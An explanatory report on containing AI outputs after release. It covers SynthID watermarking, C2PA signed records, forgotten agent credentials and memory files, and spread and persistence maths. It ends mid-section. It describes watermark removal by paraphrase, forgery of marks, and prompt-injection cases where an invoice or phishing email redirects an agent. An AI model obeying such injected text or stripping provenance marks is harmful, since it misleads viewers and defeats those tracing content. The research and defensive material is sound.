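# Limiting how far AI outputs spread, persist and get repurposed after release

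## How AI outputs travel after release, and how containment is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video on request. Agents, a newer kind of system, also take actions through software tools and accounts. Both can leave behind things that outlast the request, such as a clip that strangers share or a password that a program keeps after it no longer needs it. Containment after release means trying to limit what happens to these leftovers. It differs from controlling what a model produces because, by this stage, the developer often no longer holds them and may not know where they are.

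Three properties describe what can go wrong after an AI output is released. Spread is the number of people, accounts or machines the output reaches through copying and sharing. Persistence is how long an output, or the access someone has granted an agent, stays available or usable. Repurposing is the use of an output for something other than what it was made or released for. An output can have a lot of one property and almost none of the others.

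### A video and a forgotten agent

Suppose a comedian uses a video generator to make a twenty-second clip of a politician dancing in parliament and posts it as a joke. The generator embeds a watermark in the frames (a signal that software can detect but viewers normally can't see) and attaches a manifest, a signed record of the file's origin. The comedian adds an end card saying the clip is AI-generated. A viewer downloads the clip, trims the end card because it is dull, and uploads the rest to a second platform. Someone there records the screen, adds subtitles in another language and sends the recording to a family chat. A month later the comedian deletes the original post, but the copies remain.

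The clip has spread and outlasted its original. It has also been repurposed, since the people in the family chat take it for news footage. That change needed very little editing, and a misleading caption alone would have been enough. Clips can also be repurposed without deceiving any viewers. For example, a company could collect thousands of such clips and train its own video model on them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

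An AI-generated clip may lose the marks that identify its origin even if nobody tries to hide where it came from. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, everyday actions such as taking a screenshot or converting a file can strip a signed record, and edits such as heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable.

The second case involves an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as usually a language model joined to external tools, data sources, a memory and some means of planning. Suppose a small company sets one up to clear a backlog of supplier invoices. An employee gives it a key to the accounting service, which is a string of characters that software presents instead of logging in. The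 agent keeps notes in a memory file about which supplier uses which reference number and who approves large payments. It clears the backlog in a week, but the employee then changes jobs and nobody switches anything off.

Memory files of this sort are ordinary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, describes one in Gemini CLI, a command-line agent with a tool that appends notes to a file called GEMINI.md. The survey reports that the notes stay in the project and that later sessions load them into their opening instructions.

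In the invoice case, the key and the file are still on one machine. They haven't spread, but they persist for longer every day. Both are agent artifacts, meaning things that an agent uses or leaves behind and that can go on having effects. An installed add-on or a scheduled job would also count. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents store, describes a lifecycle for this material that includes writing, retrieving, forgetting and rollback (a return to an earlier state). The company planned for writing and retrieving, but not for forgetting or rollback.

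*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, treats stored observations and "authority persistence" as different kinds of risk. Authority persistence means that an agent keeps credentials or permission to act after the original interaction has ended. An out-of-date note can mislead a later session about who approves payments, while a working key gives whoever holds it access to the accounts. The combination is worse than either alone, because a scheduled job could restart the agent a year later and have it pay suppliers under rules the company has since dropped.

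Repurposing happens when someone else finds a use for the arrangement. A thief might copy the key and read the books. Or an incoming invoice might contain an instruction to send future payments to a new bank account, and the agent might comply. The second case is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email secretly aimed at the agent monitoring the inbox, to persuade it to download malware.

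### Where a tool can take hold

A containment tool can act on roughly four things: the content, the channel the content moves through, the access an agent holds, or the person who later uses the output.

Watermarks, signed records and visible labels are applied to the content itself. Their advantage is that in principle they go wherever the file goes, including to platforms the developer has never dealt with. But they have no effect on their own. A watermark in the dancing clip, for example, changes nothing until software looks for it and a person or platform responds.

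Tools that act on the channel give users little say, but they work only on the platform that applies them. A platform can take the clip down, refuse new uploads that match it, or cap how many chats a user can forward it to. In the comedian's case, the second platform and the family chat would each have needed its own takedown.

Access is the easiest of the four to control because a copied key, unlike a copied video, works only while the accounting service accepts it. The service can set the key to expire automatically, revoke it early, or restrict its scope, which is the list of actions and data it allows. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states the corresponding rule for agents that hand work to other agents: each hand-over must narrow the set of permitted actions. These controls depend on the service checking permissions, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns about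 systems that check them only at start-up and then keep relying on an outdated "allow" decision.

Tools that act on the later user are mostly rules, such as a legal duty to label a deepfake on publication or contract terms against distillation. They can cover uses that no technical mark could prevent, if someone can identify the user and the user has something to lose. The categories overlap in practice. For example, defending agents against instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next can mean both filtering the messages between agents (the channel) and limiting what each agent can do (the access).

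### How many copies does a mark reach?

For marks, the quantity of interest is the share of copies on which somebody ends up acting. It is a product of four shares:

share acted on = marked × survives × read × acted on

"Marked" is the share of AI-made copies that carried the mark at the start. "Survives" is the share of those marks still detectable where the copy ends up. "Read" is the share of surviving marks that a person or program checks, and the final factor is the share of those checks that lead to a response, such as a platform adding a label. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) describes losses at several of these points: metadata can disappear, watermarks can degrade, and labels help only where people come across the content.

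In an example with invented numbers, 900 of 1,000 copies of AI-made clips start with a watermark. The watermark survives in 60% of those, or 540. Platforms check 30% of the 540, or 162, and respond to half of those, or 81. They therefore respond to about 8% of all the copies, even though each step succeeds at least 30% of the time.

The multiplication also shows which improvements would help most. An indestructible watermark would raise survival from 60% to 100% and the result from 81 copies to 135. Doubling the share of platforms' checking from 30% to 60% would raise the result from 81 to 162. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so even a very durable watermark is a weak safeguard if few platforms look for it.

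Using two marks raises survival, because a copy needs to keep only one of them. Suppose the signed record survives in 30% of copies and the watermark in 60%. If the losses were independent, at least one mark would survive in 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 72% of copies. They probably aren't independent, since a screen recording removes the record and may well damage the watermark too. When losses tend to coincide like this, the true figure falls between 60% and 72%. The gain disappears unless whoever checks the copy looks for both marks.

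The formula gives every copy the same weight, although one copy may have a million viewers and another none, so a platform that checks only its most-viewed videos could do more good than its "read" share suggests. The formula also counts only AI-made copies, so a detector that wrongly flagged half of all genuine footage would score no worse. A false-alarm rate therefore has to be reported alongside it. A missing mark does not prove that a person made the clip, because, according to OpenAI's help page, the generator may not have supported marking or the mark may have been lost on the way.

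### Copies that produce copies

A standard measure of spread, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the reproduction number, R. It is the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one causes. If each person who receives a dancing clip passes it on to 0.9 others on average, R is 0.9.

When R is below 1, a simple sum gives the total. One original leads to R copies in the first round of sharing. Each of those leads to R more, making R² in the second round, then R³ in the third, and so on:

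1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

One seed leads to about 1/(1 − R) copies in all, including itself. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) derives this result for chains of reposts and calls R the branching factor. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) uses the same expression for the average size of an outbreak.

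The formula is very uneven in its response to R:

| R | Average total copies from one seed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the total from about 1.4 to 1.25, a barely noticeable change. When R is above 1, the total grows without limit. Lowering R from 1.2 to 1.1 slows that growth, but the total stays finite only if R falls below 1.

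Real chains do stop, because fewer and fewer people are left who haven't seen the clip. Some also stop early by chance. In the model that Arinaminpathy and McLean use, a chain from a single seed dies out with probability 1/R when R is above 1, so at an R of 2 half of these chains die out. R is also an average, so it doesn't show how much spreaders vary. An R of 0.9 could mean that nearly everyone forwards the clip about once, or that one account in a thousand passes it to 900 people and the rest don't forward it at all. A cap on forwarding would have quite different effects in these two cases.

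An R computed from one platform's records will tend to be too low because it misses spread between platforms. Rizoiu and colleagues distinguish events that an earlier event triggered from "immigrants", which arrive from outside. When the viewer in the first story uploads a saved clip to the second platform, the upload looks like an immigrant in that platform's records, although it is an offspring of the comedian's post. R can also change as content spreads. Arinaminpathy and McLean mainly study pathogens that become better at spreading as they pass through new hosts, and an edited clip can also become better at spreading if the version with subtitles appeals to more people than the original did.

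### How long things stay usable

Persistence is measured by the mean time that items stay usable. A key is usable from when it is issued until it stops working, and a posted image is usable until the copy comes down.

The median is the better average in many other settings, but the mean is right here because it reflects the rare key that is left active for a long time. If the owners of a company's ten keys revoke nine after one day and forget the tenth, which works for 1,000 days, the median lifetime is one day, which makes the company look careful. The mean is about 101 days, nearly all of it from the forgotten key. An automatic expiry at 90 days would lower the mean to 9.9 days without affecting the other nine keys.

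This average has to include items that are still live. If an auditor counts only revoked keys, the average leaves out the forgotten ones and looks better than it should. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, which could have revealed the invoice agent.

A copy can produce new copies only while it is available, so persistence affects spread. In the model of Rizoiu and colleagues, R is a copy's total onward sharing over its lifetime, most of which happens while the content is fresh. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that R is 0.9 and that half of a copy's onward sharing happens on its first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. If platforms removed every copy exactly one day after it appeared, R would drop to 0.45 and the average total would fall from 10 copies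 to 1.8. Removal after three days would leave 4.7. Removal after a week would leave 9.3, so it would barely reduce spread, although it would still end each copy's persistence.

Repurposing has no comparable formula because the new uses have so little in common. Researchers can measure how often one particular misuse succeeds, for instance the share of injected instructions that an agent follows.

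### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

A safeguard can fail by accident or because someone deliberately defeats it. The viewer who trimmed the end card off the clip had no interest in its origin, and neither does a platform that shrinks every upload to save storage. Someone who wants to pass the clip off as genuine has a reason to remove the safeguard.

Showing that a watermark survives accidental damage is poor evidence that it will survive deliberate removal. Accidental damage has a fairly short and stable list of causes: compression, cropping, resizing, screenshots and changes of format. An engineer can test a watermark against all of them before release and adjust it until it survives most. Someone trying to remove the watermark chooses a method after the engineer has finished, can try again after each failure, and needs to succeed only once per file. If they package the method as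 a tool, people with no skill can use it too.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) credit watermarks with resisting removal by platforms but not deliberate removal attacks. They credit signed records with resisting neither, though these records do resist forgery, because altering one breaks its signature. Even a combination of signed record, watermark and stored fingerprint (a short code computed from the content and kept in a database) earns no credit against deliberate removal. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI content also covers both hazards. Under the code, marks must withstand common processing and adversarial attacks, according to Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

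The same split applies to access. A 90-day expiry works well against forgotten keys because it takes effect even when nobody remembers the key. It does very little against a thief who uses a stolen key within the hour, where a narrow scope or quick revocation matters far more.

An average survival rate can hide targeted attacks. If a watermark survives in 60% of copies and attackers then target 2% of copies, succeeding every time, overall survival falls only to 58.8%. Most tests would miss that change, even if those few copies are the ones someone is using for fraud.

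## SynthID: an invisible watermark in text and images

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for AI-made text, images, audio and video. Google adds it to the output of its own products, and several competitors adopted it during 2026. The techniques are quite different, since the text watermark lies in which words the model picks, while software adds the image watermark to the finished picture.

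### How a tournament picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software draws one at random using those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit next, and a random number determines which is used. SynthID-Text, the text version, ties that random choice to a secret key, so anyone who has the key can later look for the connection.

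*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. The software first combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a random-looking number that is always the same for a given key and four tokens. It then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.

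The software then draws candidate words from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. It compares the candidates in pairs, using the first score in round one and the second score in round two, and breaks ties at random. The winner of the final round is the word the reader sees.

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "windy" 20%. A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates, and the draw produces grey, overcast, windy and grey again. The key and the four preceding words happen to give these scores:

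| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |

In round one, "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "windy" beats the second, both by 1 to 0. In round two, "windy" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "windy".

The scores change with the preceding four words, so the watermark doesn't consistently favor "windy", and "grey" might win in another context. Dathathri and colleagues prove that, averaged over all possible seeds, each word keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, as long as every match has two competitors. Matches with more competitors make the watermark stronger but reduce quality somewhat. The software also leaves the watermark off when the same four-token context recurs within a response, because the repeated bias could send the text into a loop.

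Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Running every round would take more than a billion candidates for each word, so a faster version calculates the odds for the whole vocabulary at once. In their test on Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the time per token rose by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

### What the detector measures

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. For each word it recomputes the seed from the four tokens before it, looks up the word's scores, and averages them over the passage:

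score = sum of all the words' scores / (number of words × number of rounds)

"Windy" contributes two 1s. Human-written text has no connection with the key, so it scores about as many 0s as 1s and averages close to 0.5. Watermarked text should average somewhat higher, and the detector compares the average with a threshold.

How much more depends on how much choice the model had. A match between two copies of the same word changes nothing. When the competitors are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both of them have a 0, which makes three times in four. For the first round this gives:

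expected score = 1/2 + 1/4 × (chance that two draws give different words)

In the weather sentence, the chance that two words drawn from the model's distribution differ is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62, so the expected score is 0.655. If the model instead gives one word 99% and another 1%, the chance is about 0.02 and the expected score is 0.505, barely distinguishable from the 0.5 expected of unmarked text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" is correct next, so there is no choice of words for the watermark to influence. Much computer code is similarly predictable. Text that a model has only proofread also carries little signal, because nearly all the words are still the human author's.

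Short passages are also hard to detect because their scores are noisy. Suppose a detector uses only first-round scores, every word is as open as the one in the weather sentence, and the threshold falsely flags about 1% of unmarked passages. The detector would catch about 9% of marked ten-word passages, 80% of those with 100 words and practically all of those with 300. In the text where one word always has a 99% probability, it would need about 55,000 words to have a 50% chance of detecting the watermark.

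Each extra round adds less evidence than the last, because earlier rounds reduce the variety among the candidate words and later matches are more often between copies of the same word. A detector can return no verdict when the score is close to the threshold. Dathathri and colleagues use this option to catch 95% of marked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate among the texts that get a verdict.

### The live test on Gemini

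Before launch, Google mainly worried that users would notice worse answers. Dathathri and colleagues therefore had a watermarked model answer a random fraction of the queries sent to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and an unwatermarked model answer an equal number. They compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across a total of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

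Most users never rate an answer, so the ratings come from a self-selected group. But because the split was random, this affects both models alike. In a smaller controlled study, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and the study found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini, which was, as far as Dathathri and colleagues knew, the first deployment of such a text watermark at scale. The live test is good evidence that the watermark is harmless to readers, but it didn't measure how often a detector would find the watermark after text was copied out of the chat window.

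### Marking an image

In the image version, described in *SynthID-Image* (2025), an encoder adds a watermark to the finished image, and a matching decoder later looks for it. There is no secret tournament during generation, and the encoder doesn't need to know which model made the image.

This lets a company add the encoder to the end of any image generator without changing the generator itself. But the encoder has to alter a finished picture, so it works under tight limits on visible change and computing time. The mark can also hold a payload, a small amount of data that Google can use differently for different models, users and settings. As with text, the decoder's output still needs a rule for what counts as a positive and when to give no verdict.

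The image mark has known weak points. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image. It also reports that heavy filters can defeat detection and that people online offer tools they say remove the mark. Social platforms often recompress uploaded files, but this usually affects the mark less than these methods do.

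### Other companies adopt the mark

By May 2026, Google had used SynthID to mark more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). On 19 May, the company announced expanded tools for checking where content came from (Richardson and Kohli, 2026). InfoQ (2026) lists four outside companies that adopted SynthID that spring: Nvidia, OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Apple will adopt it soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page.

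OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company first used SynthID for images and extended it to audio on 31 July. On 5 October, OpenAI extended its marking work to text in the EU. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed older models, some as far back as Claude Opus 3. Six of these older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Both companies cite the EU AI Act's duty to mark AI content as a reason for marking text.

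Claude and Gemini use the same technique with different keys, so a check with one's key can't recognise text from the other. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, according to EBU Spotlight. Dathathri and colleagues point out that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which people run on their own machines. Adoption has considerably raised the "marked" share in the earlier formula, but only for content from participating companies.

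### Removal rates from 2% to 98%

Published removal rates for text watermarks are all over the place. Two of them in particular look as if they can't both be right.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of automated editing on texts carrying one of three watermarks other than SynthID (KGW, SIR or Adaptive). The editing removed the mark 26.1% of the time on average. Ten volunteers compared a sample of the successful edits with the originals and judged about 60% of the edited texts to be worse. The success rate was 10.5% when counting only edits that preserved quality. Several combinations of watermark and editing method never succeeded, while the most successful one removed the mark in 75% of cases, or 49% after the quality review.

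Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether watermark evidence would stand up in court. They generated 30 short texts with an open-source version of SynthID-Text. The detector recognised only six and missed the other 80%, even though no one had tried to remove the watermark. They then used a small language model to paraphrase the texts and kept the 236 paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. Of these, 59 came from texts that the detector had recognised, and it missed 58 of those 59 (98.3%).

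The figures differ partly because they are percentages of different totals. The 58 lost detections are 24.6% of all 236 paraphrases, which is close to the figure from Harel-Canada and colleagues. But that percentage makes the watermark look more robust than it was, because the 236 include paraphrases of texts whose mark the detector never found in the first place. The 98.3% is based on 59 paraphrases of at most six original texts, so the sample is much smaller than it seems.

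Text length also affects detection. The texts in the forensic study were 50 tokens long, roughly two sentences, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues used prompts such as a request for a 500-word news article. Given the detector's arithmetic, a high miss rate is to be expected at 50 tokens. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two detectors that look for signs of AI writing instead of a watermark, and the two detectors did better on short texts.

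Tamim and Khan's results also depend heavily on the detection threshold. Their detector gave one of three verdicts, and counted a text as marked only if it scored above 0.53. All 24 missed texts fell in the "uncertain" band between 0.47 and 0.53, so the detector classified none of them as unmarked. After paraphrasing, 56 of the 58 lost detections were also "uncertain". The usable range of scores was only about 0.07 wide, and moving the threshold by 10% (about 0.05) changed 93.6% of the verdicts. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead fitted their thresholds to the scores of unmarked text, and treated a mark as gone once a score fell below a level that about 98% of unmarked texts stay under.

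SIR and Adaptive also differ from SynthID in that they use the meaning of the preceding text, which should help them survive paraphrasing. SynthID's seed depends on the exact four tokens before each word, so changing a word also disturbs the scores of the words that follow it.

Tamim and Khan tested the version of the detector in MarkLLM, a public toolkit, rather than the one Google deployed, and they write that they can't say how Google's own system would perform. Their 80% miss rate is therefore best read as applying to very short texts and one fixed threshold.

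SynthID's text watermark is weak against paraphrasing. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tested a local copy with the default settings on texts that averaged 1,000 tokens, using a threshold that allowed one false alarm in a thousand. Counting only good paraphrases, an ordinary paraphrasing model removed the watermark more than 90% of the time. The same model removed two older watermarks 2% and 26% of the time. Tamim and Khan also cite WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues. In that benchmark, SynthID's detection rate fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

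*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) appears to disagree. It reports that its best attack removed SynthID's text mark in only 14% of cases, and that translation removed it in 2–3%. But the study counted a mark as removed only when the detector's score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text scores below 0.5 only about half the time, so even an attack that erased every trace of the mark would have had a success rate near 50%. A stricter detector might not have flagged many of the texts that the study counted as still marked.

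| Study | Watermark | What counted as removal | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | KGW, SIR, Adaptive | Score in the normal range for unmarked text | 26.1%; 10.5% after quality review |
| Tamim and Khan | SynthID-Text, public toolkit | Loss of a "marked" verdict | 98.3% of texts first detected |
| Jovanović and colleagues | SynthID-Text, default settings | Good paraphrase below a strict threshold | Above 90% |
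| Ng and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Score below 0.5 | At most 14% |

Together, these results suggest that a long passage will usually keep its watermark if someone copies it and changes a few words, but will usually lose it if another model rewrites all of it. People often ask models for rewrites, so some will remove the watermark without meaning to.

### Can any watermark survive every attack?

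In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain conditions, an attacker can remove any watermark without significantly degrading the text or image. Harel-Canada and colleagues summarize the argument before replying to it.

An attacker can remove a watermark without the key or any knowledge of the scheme by making many small random edits to the answer and rejecting any that would leave it poorly written or otherwise of low quality. After enough edits, the result no longer depends on the original answer, only on which acceptable answers can be reached from one another by small edits. Those links are the same whatever watermark the original carried, so the result is in effect an ordinary answer, and a detector that seldom raises false alarms will seldom flag it.

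The proof assumes that each edit has a fixed chance of preserving quality and that the attacker can tell when it has. It also assumes that any acceptable answer can be reached from any other through a series of acceptable answers, and that repeated edits remove the influence of the starting answer reasonably fast. The attacker's own model should also be much weaker than the watermarked one, since otherwise the attacker could use it to write a fresh answer and ignore the watermarked one.

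Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in practice. They gave language models edited texts and asked which of two originals each had come from. Stronger models took over the cases that weaker ones failed, and together they identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, some after 1,000 editing steps, so the starting point was still visible. The best automatic judge of quality reached only 77.4% on a standard accuracy measure (the F1 score), and such errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. The researchers also question whether the map is connected, because a good story in the style of *Star Wars* can't turn into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits without passing through some muddled hybrids.

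This is a good reply to one kind of attack, but it doesn't show that watermarks are secure in general. A text can keep its plot and argument, which is enough for a reader to trace it to its source, while losing the word choices that carry the mark. Jovanović and colleagues made paraphrases like this without a long random walk. The judges are also likely to improve, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say that better reasoning models could reach the accuracy the attack needs. The theorem doesn't account for how long removal takes. One of the editing tools Harel-Canada and colleagues used took 213 seconds per step, and a watermark that is slow to remove will still deter people who have little to gain from removing it.

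### Forged marks and false alarms

Someone might also forge a watermark, for instance to make abusive text look like the work of a particular company's model. Jovanović and colleagues tested this on their local copy. They counted a forgery as successful only if the text was of high quality and fooled the detector at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. The success rate was 4%, compared with more than 80% for some older watermarks. Tripling the data from the watermarked model raised the rate to 15%, but a second type of detector, which is also trained to recognize the model's own writing, reduced it to 5%. A separate test could also detect statistical traces in the forged texts.

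SynthID's resistance to forgery and its weakness against paraphrase are related. Making the seed depend on more of the preceding text makes the pattern harder to learn, and so harder to forge, but Jovanović and colleagues identify this dependence as the biggest cause of the mark's fragility. Google's default settings favour protection against forgery, which seems the better choice for a mark that might be used to accuse someone.

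Ordinary false alarms may do more harm than forgery. In Tamim and Khan's test, the detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), and one flagged sample was a standard typing-practice sentence. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them from a watermarked model, with a detector that catches 95% of marked text. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the university would make about 48 correct accusations and 10 wrong ones. At 5.4%, it would make about 51 wrong ones, more than half of all accusations.

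Even a genuine watermark can mislead people about who wrote a text. According to Anthropic's help page, people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so the output may be marked even though the ideas came from somewhere else. A translation carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every word. The pattern can also appear in the output of a different model that someone trained on marked text. A positive result is evidence that a given model probably handled the text at some point, but it doesn't establish who wrote it.

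### Who can run a detector

Access to detectors for pictures, video and sound is now fairly open. Google first limited its SynthID Detector website to journalists and other testers but has since opened it to everyone. It covers files from Google and partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and people can also check files in Gemini, Search and Chrome. OpenAI has a public checker for images, audio files and PDFs from its own tools. EBU Spotlight notes that OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video, so some journalists check screenshots from a clip instead.

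Access to watermark detection is more restricted for text. Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview, open only to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers, so an ordinary reader who suspects that Claude wrote a review can't use it to check.

Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, point out that people can use an open detector to check whether their attempt to remove a mark has worked. The results of Harel-Canada and colleagues give an idea of how much this helps, with the average removal rate rising from 26% to 36% if the attacker can stop when the detection score is lowest. Huang and colleagues also worry about privacy, since anyone with a detector could scan a person's public posts to learn which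 topics they need AI help with. They propose keys that work only on certain kinds of content, so that a conference organiser, for example, could check only papers in one subject area. So far this exists as a prototype.

Public detectors often don't work very well. In August 2026, just after California and the EU brought in rules on detection, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies whose tools generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. They ran 243 tests, and only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

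These checks tested each company's tool on that company's own output, which should be the easiest case. Copies that have since been altered are harder to identify. EBU Spotlight cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own AI-generated images after cropping. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

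## Content Credentials: signed records on files posted to social platforms

Content Credentials can carry a file's whole history because software stores them next to the picture or sound. A watermark is hidden in the picture or sound itself and has room for little more than an identifier. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes the standard for Content Credentials.

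### What goes into a manifest

The comedian's video generator attached a manifest to the dancing clip. A manifest has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which links those statements to whoever is making them; and a digital signature, which makes later changes detectable (C2PA, 2025).

Two assertions are compulsory. The first lists what someone did to the file. For a clip made from a text prompt, C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a "created" action and a code meaning that a trained model produced the content. The second, a "hard binding", ties the manifest to the file with a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string.

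When the comedian adds the end card, an editing program that supports the standard writes a second manifest. It lists the original clip as the "parent", records the edit and contains a new hash. Footage from elsewhere would be listed as a "component" and a text prompt as an "input". Each edit adds to the history, as long as every program used writes a manifest.

To sign a manifest, the company running the generator uses a private key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, issues a certificate linking the company to the matching public key. Websites prove their identity to browsers with the same kind of certificate. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. Software that checks the clip goes through three steps:

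1. It uses the public key to check the signature. This fails if anyone has altered the statements since signing.
2. It checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the trust list.
3. It computes the hash of the clip again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

Certificates expire, so a signer can add a timestamp from an independent authority to show that the certificate was still valid when the file was signed. The signer can also include evidence that the certificate had not been revoked, which C2PA recommends but doesn't require.

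If the clip passes, it is the same content the signer made those statements about. The statements may still be false, and C2PA doesn't claim otherwise.

### Why an upload breaks the tie

When the second platform compresses the clip to save storage, the file's data changes, although viewers see the same dance. The hash no longer matches, so the old manifest would fail the third step. Many platforms remove the manifest. A platform could instead sign a new manifest that names the upload as the parent and lists the compression as an edit, but it would need signing software and its own certificate.

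A screen recording loses the manifest because the recorder makes a new file from what appears on the screen. C2PA's security guidance says the design does not protect against someone removing a manifest completely.

### Finding a lost record again

C2PA's "durable" credentials are meant to be recoverable after they are stripped from a file. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes how they work. The generator first embeds a watermark holding a short identifier and a pointer to an online store. It then computes a fingerprint, a perceptual hash that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. It adds the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest, signs everything, and puts one copy in the file and another in the store.

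Suppose someone in the family chat wants to know where the subtitled clip came from. Checking software reads the watermark and fetches the stored manifest. It compares fingerprints, in case someone has copied the watermark from another video, and then checks the signature. If the watermark is gone too, the software can search the store by fingerprint. That search may return several near matches, so C2PA advises having a person review them.

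The recovered manifest still contains the hash of the original file, which a re-encoded copy can't match. The relative therefore learns where the clip probably came from, but has no proof that this copy is unaltered.

Storing manifests online also creates a privacy risk. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that some photojournalists won't want any record of their work on a server. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British cyber agencies, favours the durable version. It also warns that a missing record should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people may have good reasons for leaving one out.

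### Which uploads got a label

By February 2026, more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, according to C2PA. Most people will benefit only if the platforms they use read the records and display a label.

Indicator tested this in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. In the earlier formula, records used only internally survive and are read, and the loss occurs at the final step.

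Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for its second audit, in March 2026. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and even the device used for the upload. Meta's generator didn't appear to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

On 21 September 2026, researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen ran a test with more generators (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). They prompted ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so the test produced 17 files. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos on YouTube, for a total of 59 uploads. After 24 hours, the platforms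 had labelled 36 of them (61%).

Eleven of the files carried a manifest that a public checking tool could verify. Four had only unsigned metadata (descriptive data that anyone can edit), and two had a visible logo but no machine-readable signal. Splitting the results this way shows how much the manifest mattered:

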